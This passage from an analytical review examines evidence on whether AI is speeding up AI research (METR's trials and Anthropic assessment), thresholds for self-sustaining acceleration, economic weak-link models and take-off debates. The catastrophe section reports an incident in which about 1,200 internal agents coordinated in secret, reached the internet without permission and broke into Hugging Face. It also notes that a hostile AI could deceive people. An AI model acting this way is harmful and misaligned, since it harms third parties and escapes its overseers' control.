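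This pattern would produce a jump in progress with each new model, followed by a return to the pace set by people. The jump can be small even when AI greatly improves one part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use one unit of compute. If AI makes one of them need 100 times less, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Some improvements can also only go so far. If a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, even a perfect programmer can only double that speed.

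Cunningham and Shetty do not think their model rules out a self-sustaining loop. The basic version holds the robot's height fixed, but a better AI model can reach higher branches. Human discoveries also create new easy gains, because a new design like the Transformer comes with many details that nobody has yet tuned. Their evidence is from early 2026, and AI models have improved a lot since. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 required more than shallow adjustments, although a proof is much easier to check than a new way of training a large model.

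The outcome depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current AI can find. If doubling AI's time horizon lets it find enough of them to more than double the next generation's horizon, progress accelerates without human help. If there are few left within its new reach, progress stalls. A company could test this by giving successive models the same unoptimised program and the same number of chips, then checking whether the gains get larger from one model to the next.

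## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but it is hard to measure how much this speeds up research, because nobody can observe the same company doing the same year's work without AI. Researchers have tried to estimate the effect with controlled trials, staff surveys and, in autumn 2026, an examination of one company's internal records. These studies measure different things, and their results range from work taking longer with AI in early 2025 to a doubling of the pace of progress by October 2026.

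### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they already knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task, because they might otherwise have saved it for the tasks that suited it. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, according to METR's announcement, which habryka (2025) reposted as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

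The programmers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. They had expected it to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut that time by 20 percent. A participant who works on the code of the website LessWrong described some of the lost time in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The AI would finish without the programmer noticing, and it kept making the same small coding style mistakes, which someone then had to fix. A sound when the AI finished and standing instructions about style would have prevented much of this.

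METR called the result a snapshot of one setting. People who know a project very well probably benefit least from help with it, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but by February 2026 a growing number of developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They are probably the people AI helps most, so losing them makes AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

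### What staff report

Surveys are easier to run, and they have produced much higher figures. Around March 2026, METR asked technical workers how AI affected the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. Cunningham and colleagues give the reported productivity gains as 1.4- to 2-fold. In April, Anthropic published a figure of about fourfold for its own staff in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its tests.

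In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that if the fourfold gain were literal, Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. He considers a gain that large very unlikely.

People probably misjudge the speedup partly because they imagine doing today's tasks by hand. An engineer might say that AI wrote a small tool in ten minutes that would have taken a day, but without AI the engineer might never have made the tool. The 2025 trial also showed that people can be wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, even on tasks they have just finished.

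METR (2026) had similar doubts about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that its models were far from automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Counting lines of code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but the counts are hard to interpret. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each adding about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and every project still needs as much planning and review as before. Even if coding became instant, the engineer could only finish twice as many projects. An eightfold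 rise in code would then mean more code per project, and the extra code is probably worth less.

Anthropic has also compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's decisions were better than the researchers' 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. That suggests AI now helps with more than writing code, though making one good decision in a project is easier than running the whole project.

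Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend combining surveys with company records, such as how researchers spend their time and the share of the research budget spent on compute rather than staff. No single measure is good enough, but each can make up for weaknesses in the others. Companies treat many of these records as trade secrets, so outsiders had seen little such data before METR's autumn 2026 assessment.

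### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future one. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

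On 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence that METR could publish comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI:

| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
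| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR gets a lower figure when it includes other developers' scores, and it offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including their scores hides part of a real acceleration. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, with the best models scoring close to the maximum.

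Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no change in the pace before or after. The recent unreleased models don't fit that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits the data quite well. If that is right, some of the apparent doubling was a one-time gain.

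Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers. The removed evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. According to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

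Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR disclosed that a team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capability research. These disclosures are a reason to take METR's conclusions seriously, but they don't replace the missing data.

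*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's redactions matter most for this finding, because outsiders cannot check it without the removed details. The finding also covers only a year, so it is weak evidence about whether chips would hold back a much larger workforce of AI researchers.

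Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the central estimate in the report's private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

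Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of capabilities progress that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in its review of Anthropic's risk report and had not seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic said in a filing with American regulators that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

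### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) arrive at the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

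They stress that a 1.7-fold acceleration of all progress is a much bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which more productive staff do not automatically provide. The recent trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. If growth in training compute supplied half of those earlier points and still supplies the same number, the contribution from all other sources rose from under 8 points a year to over 21, or about 2.8-fold.

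Greenblatt has proposed a simple formula for how researchers and research compute contribute to this other part:

software progress = constant × labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, researchers would have to become about 6.5 times as productive to speed up software progress 2.8-fold, which is a larger gain than even Anthropic's staff reported. If the true acceleration of all progress is only 1.4-fold, they would need to become only about three times as productive. Either the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate, or something besides researchers' productivity contributed a good deal.

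In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once growth in research compute is included. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour makes software progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling compute makes it 1.37 times as fast. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast, but anyone who ignored the extra compute would credit the whole increase to labour.

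METR's finding about training compute does not answer this objection, because experiments also use compute. A better answer is that AI made experiments more worthwhile and so caused the extra spending. That would be a fair explanation of Anthropic's progress. But in a software-only acceleration the stock of chips is fixed, so AI can contribute only through labour.

METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

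### Google DeepMind's steadier record

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to having used more compute and invested more.

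A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's most senior executives, sounded much more impressed. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Both statements could be true. If discoveries are getting harder to make, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its pace, so AI could be contributing a lot even while the index stays steady. Something may also have changed between October and late November. But a record of measurements is better evidence than a remark in an interview, especially a remark by an executive with products to promote. Google DeepMind's result doesn't contradict METR's, since the two companies may differ, but it is a good reason not to assume that the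 whole industry has doubled its pace.

### The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

AI could double the pace of research without starting a runaway process. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. In September 2026, seven weeks before METR published its assessment, they estimated how close AI was to this point. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

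return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of ln(algorithmic efficiency) > 1

- They take the return to research to be 1, on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year (ln 3 / ln 3).
- They take the number of ECI points to be 6.5, from the slope that relates capability to training compute.
- The gain in research effort per point is the unknown, and it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

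The 15 percent is roughly how much research effort grows for each point gained on the ECI. When algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, it adds about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3), and research effort also triples in that year. If the company stopped adding people and chips, AI would have to supply all of that growth in effort.

Next, they estimated what AI has supplied so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the average gain is:

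ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per ECI point

Meeting the threshold over those 16 points would have taken roughly a tenfold gain in productivity. The true average is probably well below 9 percent, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and covers only people's own work, while research also needs compute for experiments.

The threshold itself depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is in dispute. The slope of 6.5 implies about twofold a year, and the shallower Llama 3.1 slope about twelvefold. If research effort still triples every year, the thresholds are:

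| ECI points per unit of ln(efficiency) | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Points a year from algorithms | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 3-fold (the published calculation) | 7.1 | 15% |
| 6.5 | 2-fold | 4.5 | 24% |
| 3.5 | 12-fold | 8.7 | 13% |

All three thresholds are above 9 percent. If research effort has only doubled each year, the threshold in the first row falls to about 10 percent and the margin nearly disappears. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the compute that companies use to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort, including this compute, has grown faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold is higher.

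The comparison's main weakness is that it averages over a year and a half. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent a point, but the most recent gains would be about 19 percent a point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also call the calculation very rough.

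METR's assessment suggests that the recent gains have been larger than the earlier ones, but its figures can't be used directly in the formula. METR measured how fast capability is rising, whereas the formula uses the increase in research effort that each point of capability brings. Anthropic's index also uses a different scale from the public ECI, so a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

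### Davidson's reading of the evidence

METR's assessment made Tom Davidson, who studies take-off at the research organisation Forethought, much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

He assesses the second by dividing the loop into three steps. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate rise in ECI brought a large increase in labour.

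Davidson's main argument about bottlenecks concerns the second step. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, extra labour would have made little difference unless compute also began to grow faster. Progress roughly doubled anyway, so he rejects the strongest version of the bottleneck argument, which he has seen economists endorse. A bottleneck could still appear once there is far more AI labour. Progress may also depend on algorithms that work only in ever larger training runs, although METR did not find an approaching bottleneck, which is some evidence against this.

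The argument counts against labour and compute being perfect complements, but it leaves much room for weaker bottlenecks. With an elasticity of substitution of one half and equal weights, for example, four times the labour would raise research effort 1.6-fold, although no amount of labour could more than double it. A company could therefore speed up substantially shortly before reaching that limit. Davidson also assumes that growth in compute has not accelerated. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic gave its researchers much more compute for experiments, the acceleration is weaker evidence that more labour can speed up research without more compute.

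Davidson raised his estimate of the third step only a little. Some of the recent progress came from new opportunities, such as reinforcement learning, which let the same effort improve capability more. He points out that anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should give more weight to this explanation, because anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must conclude that at least one step is stronger than they thought.

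He still thinks progress may or may not keep accelerating. Even if it does not, he expects full automation of AI research to make that research two to three times as fast, which he believes would already be too fast for people to handle.

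## Why capable AI may change the world more slowly than it improves

AI research could speed up several-fold while hospitals, factories and governments carry on at their usual pace. For example, a drug might need ten years to reach patients, including six in clinical trials. If AI made everything except the trials ten times faster, the other four years would shrink to 0.4, and the programme would still take 6.4 years. Even if AI did that other work instantly, the programme would take six years because of the trials, a kind of bottleneck that economists call a weak link.

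The same sum works for any process whose steps follow one another:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Here s is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and k is how many times faster AI makes that part. For the drug, s is 0.4. Making that part ten times faster speeds up the whole programme by a factor of 1.56, and making it a million times faster speeds it up by a factor of 1.67. So a far more capable AI might get the drug to patients only a few months sooner.

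### Weak links across an economy

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to whole economies. They treated AI as the latest stage of automation, which Jones (2025) traced back to looms and steam engines in a talk at the International Monetary Fund. In their model, growth can explode if AI automates every task in both production and research. If some tasks still need people, those tasks may limit overall growth.

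In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) put numbers on the idea. They ask what would happen if AI could do some tasks in unlimited amounts and nothing else changed:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Now s is the share of all spending that goes on those tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. With σ at 0.5, the formula gives the same answer as adding up the years of the drug programme.

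| Tasks that AI can do without limit | Share of spending | Output multiplied by (σ = 0.3) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All office and other mental work | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Unlimited free software would make Americans only about 1 or 2 percent richer, since they would still need houses, food and nurses. Even unlimited mental work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be half of all paid labour, would raise output by only 19 percent at their preferred σ. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation assumes that everyone AI replaces stays idle, when some could retrain as nurses or electricians. The figure also depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured in an economy where AI does all the office work, because no such economy exists yet.

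Computers are the best precedent. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises Jones's argument, adds that American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet all arrived in that time, and apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

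This record is good evidence that one spectacular technology doesn't necessarily speed up a whole economy. But none of those inventions could do most of the work people do, and pessimists expect AI to do that.

### How fast the human share of work shrinks

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future from their estimates of the past. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. A machine gets better at its task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than a person does, so the economy gains mainly from automating more tasks. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have missed 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023. The estimates of task shares are shaky because the two economists made them by asking ChatGPT's research tool when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic".

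If the share of income that goes to the owners of machines stays steady, their model reduces to a simple rule:

yearly growth in income per person ≈ g + x / (1 − σ)

- g is how fast people improve at the work that is left to them. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.5 percent a year.
- x is how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. Since 1950 it has shrunk by about 1.7 percent a year.

With σ at 0.3, automation contributes about 2.4 points of growth. Other influences subtract roughly 0.6 points, leaving total growth close to the familiar 2 percent.

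If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth accelerates, but only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This second scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the recent US rate, so it describes a break from past growth that has not yet happened.

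In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that nothing about this model is particular to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so it cannot represent AI research that mainly improves AI. Companies would also have strong reasons to aim their inventions at whatever was holding them back. And in fields such as programming, AI is starting to look like a digital worker. The number of digital workers grows with investment, while the human workforce hardly grows.

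The objection about AI research is sound, but the one about digital workers matters less than it seems to. The model treats a digital worker as a machine that has become good enough for the task, so if such workers arrive quickly, x is larger. Companies have also had good reasons for decades to automate nursing and house repairs, and the historical figures already include whatever success they had.

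Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner than Jones expects. Under the rule above, that would require the human share of tasks to shrink by about 21 percent a year, about 12 times as fast as it has since 1950. Much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists is therefore about x. AI could raise x enormously, but x also depends on automating tasks such as wiring buildings and looking after confused patients at night, so progress in programming and mathematics is weak evidence of how high it will go.

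### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects much faster change than most economists do, yet he starts from the same idea. An air force with too few planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei asks what plays the part of the planes once intelligence is plentiful. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and he lists five things that would still hold it back:

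- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow and animals age at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks such constraints have held back nuclear power and even elevators.
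- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit reliably on a chip.

He expects these limits, except for the physical laws, to constrain AI heavily at first and less over time, because AI can help find ways around them. For example, a better laboratory model of a disease might replace some animal experiments. He concludes that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

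He bases his case for such a large gain on how biology has advanced. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. More good researchers might have greatly shortened such delays, and different groups could have worked on most of the discoveries at the same time.

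Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, which supports his argument. By a common rule of thumb, a drug that shifts patients' results by a fifth of their normal spread needs about 400 people in each group, and a drug with four times that effect needs about 25. Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works well, and they approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID within nine months. If a strong drug needed one year of trials instead of six, and AI did the other four years of work ten times faster, the ten-year programme would take 1.4 years.

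A delay also doesn't necessarily limit output. If every drug spends six years in trials, patients wait six years for the first AI-designed drugs, but a thousand more could be in trials behind them. The number of new treatments each year could jump once the wait ends. But trials need doctors and willing patients, who can't be copied, so the jump would be smaller than the supply of promising drugs would allow. Treatments for ageing would be slower still, because researchers might have to wait decades to see whether people live longer.

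Amodei applies the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He says in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* that this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit its effects. One commenter in an online discussion of the essay asks how anybody could be confident that there is no way round these bottlenecks, when AI might put more thought into a problem than civilisation has put into any subject so far. Nobody can be sure of that for most of the five bottlenecks. But finding a way round a slow experiment usually takes other experiments, which still run at the old speed.

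### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think even Amodei's timetable is far too short. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "AI as Normal Technology", forecasts transformation over decades. They use "normal" to include even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society as slowly as those did, and think people can stay in control of it.

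They divide the route into stages, each with its own pace. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs every stage with the kind of evidence that measures it:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, meaning useful products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Surveys |
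| Adaptation of working life and institutions | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics |

The switch to electric motors in factories shows why adaptation takes longest. At first, owners put one large motor where the steam engine had stood and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. A company that adds a chatbot to its old procedures may be at a similar early stage.

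Slow adoption can also slow AI's improvement. Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. A self-driving car, for example, needs time on real roads before anyone can trust it on more of them. In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, higher economic output pays for more chips and data, so AI that earns little in the wider economy gets less of both.

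By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen AI prove famous theorems and write most of the code at AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving fast. They also tested whether AI can automate AI research, and report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They still expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI changes society.

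Kapoor and colleagues improve on the usual bottleneck argument in their discussion of medicine. Sceptics often say only that clinical trials will hold up AI-designed drugs. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. This brings them closer to Amodei than they suggest. They cite his essay as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks, although half of his argument is a list of them. The remaining disagreement is about how quickly institutions will change. Public resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, which Kapoor and colleagues mention, is a discouraging precedent.

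### What the economic data show

Smith wrote on Noahpinion in 2026 that American productivity growth was fairly strong but not amazing, and that he saw no significant disruption of employment overall. Long-distance trucking, which people once expected AI to take over early, employed slightly more drivers than a decade before. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) reports that American output per hour grew 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown 1.6 percent a year since. AI could therefore add 0.7 percentage points a year and only return growth to its earlier rate.

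Many people can use AI with little effect on productivity if they use it for only a small share of their working hours. Narayanan's slides give early figures for the United States, where 40 percent of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. If AI saves a quarter of the time in those hours, output per hour rises by 0.125 to 0.875 percent. These usage figures predate the wide use of AI agents, so they are probably too low for late 2026.

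Economists who start from such estimates disagree. Jones and Tonetti cite a forecast by Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises this to 0.7 points. Over ten years, these rates would raise productivity by about 1 percent and 7 percent, respectively. Both forecasts date from 2024, and neither allows for AI agents that can do several days of programming.

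There are some signs of disruption. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) reports a Stanford finding that the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service, fell by 16 percent between 2022 and 2025, while employment of experienced workers in those occupations held steady. AI may be the cause, since it does best at the well-defined tasks that companies give to beginners. But technology companies also hired more people than usual during the pandemic and cut back afterwards, which could explain part of the fall.

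Gains in science could keep contributing to growth. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) compare AI with earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everyone had one, whereas the microscope's effects can last much longer because it leads to further discoveries.

Testing could limit how much AI speeds up science. Amodei notes that animal experiments can take months and human ones often take years, so if AI helps scientists produce hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested ideas will pile up. A longer backlog would still have some value, because a scientist with fifty untested ideas can test the best five, and AI may help choose them.

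### Whether slow effects will stay slow

The economic data so far are strong evidence against the expectation that capable AI would transform the economy as soon as it appeared. Smith quotes a conference guest who said that if he had seen today's AI a few years earlier, he would have assumed that the world would look far more transformed by now, with much higher growth. Many people evidently underestimated how long capable AI would take to change the economy.

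The results are much less informative about the next twenty years. Jones and Tonetti tried three endings in the version of their simulation that follows historical patterns: machines eventually do every task, always leave 3 percent of tasks to people, or approach full automation without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5 percent a year in the second. Yet the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so decades of modest growth would be compatible with all of them.

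In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5, halving the share of work that needs people always doubles output, whether the share falls from 100 to 50 percent or from 10 to 5. If AI takes over 5 percent of all work each year, the first doubling takes ten years, and the last one before full automation takes one year. Early effects would therefore be small in both a slow future and an explosive one.

AI's economic effects also take time to appear. The best models of late 2026 could do jobs that take a person three days, and a company needs longer than a few months to reorganise around such a tool. Economic statistics come later still. But anyone can defend a failed forecast by saying that the effects are still to come, so it helps to name a measurement that could count against the forecast. How fast the human share of work shrinks is a better measure than economic growth. If AI agents keep improving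 and that share still shrinks by less than 2 percent a year, forecasts of slow growth will look much stronger. If it starts shrinking by 10 percent a year, an economist could notice long before incomes took off.

### Copies, know-how and robots

Smith expects large effects mainly because companies can make more AI workers by building data centres, whereas the supply of people depends on birth rates. He compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. It removes the shortage of labour for tasks that AI can do, but by itself does nothing for other tasks, which is why the second row of the table above stops at 19 percent even with unlimited mental work.

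The second weak link that AI might remove is know-how that nobody has written down. Smith's examples are the mirror-makers at Zeiss and the Chinese refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate. The refiners have spent four decades learning small tricks for separating them cheaply. Smith hopes AI could shorten this learning if American refiners recorded everything their workers did. Each trick AI suggests would still need a trial in a real plant. The gain would come from choosing better trials and running many of them, much as in biology.

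Physical work needs robots, and robots could build more robots. Suppose a million capable robots existed and could double their number every year, building the factories and power supply they needed along the way. There would be a billion after ten years. If they doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. The pace therefore depends on the doubling time, which includes the time needed for mining, construction and making the slowest component. Cheap batteries help, as Smith notes, and people could speed up the early doublings by converting existing factories. But a pessimist who expects AI to dominate the physical world within months of surpassing people must assume a doubling time far shorter than the time a car company takes to build one plant.

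### What a catastrophe would need

Some kinds of harm avoid most of these delays because they don't require new factories, new laws or willing customers. A cyberattack travels through existing networks, and persuasion works on people who already hold power. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, each meant to work alone on a test of hacking skills, coordinated through a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.

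Jones argues that weak links, which slow the benefits of AI, may make its dangers arrive sooner, because damaging a single link can stop the whole chain. Under the formula for the drug programme, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent, but an attack that destroyed 99 percent of the economy's software (k = 0.01) would reduce output by about two-thirds. People would find substitutes and restore backups, so the real loss would be smaller and shorter, but the asymmetry would remain.

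Defenders can use AI as well. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to keep pace in largely digital fields, since both can move at the speed of AI. That seems right for finding software flaws and writing fixes. But installing a fix takes longer where, for example, a hospital has to test it on old equipment first, so attackers may keep an advantage where failure is most dangerous. Defenders are worse off in biology, because a virus spreads by itself while a vaccine has to be given to each person.

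Some of Amodei's limits also apply only to an AI that respects them. He notes that AI with good aims would not want to break laws or harm people to go faster. A hostile AI would still have to wait for cells to grow and machines to run, but it would not wait for regulators. It could also pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes ordering materials and directing people.

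Pessimists' scenarios differ in how much weak links would slow them. An AI that crashes the banking system or helps someone release a virus needs skill, access and perhaps a small laboratory. An AI that seizes political power through persuasion needs people to carry out its orders, which takes some time, but it needs hardly any new technology. Weak links protect people much better against an AI that tries to do without humans altogether. It would have to keep power stations, mines and chip factories running with robots alone, including the work that relies on know-how nobody has written down. Until it could do that, killing everyone would also cut off its own electricity and spare parts.

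## What fast take-off forecasts assume and how predictions have fared

A take-off forecast requires estimates of all the factors involved, including how fast compute will grow, how much research AI can take over and how quickly discoveries get harder. Most of these estimates are guesses, and in each of the best-known forecasts one or two of them largely determine whether take-off lasts months or decades. Some of the forecasts are now old enough to compare with what has happened.

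### Davidson's compute-centric model

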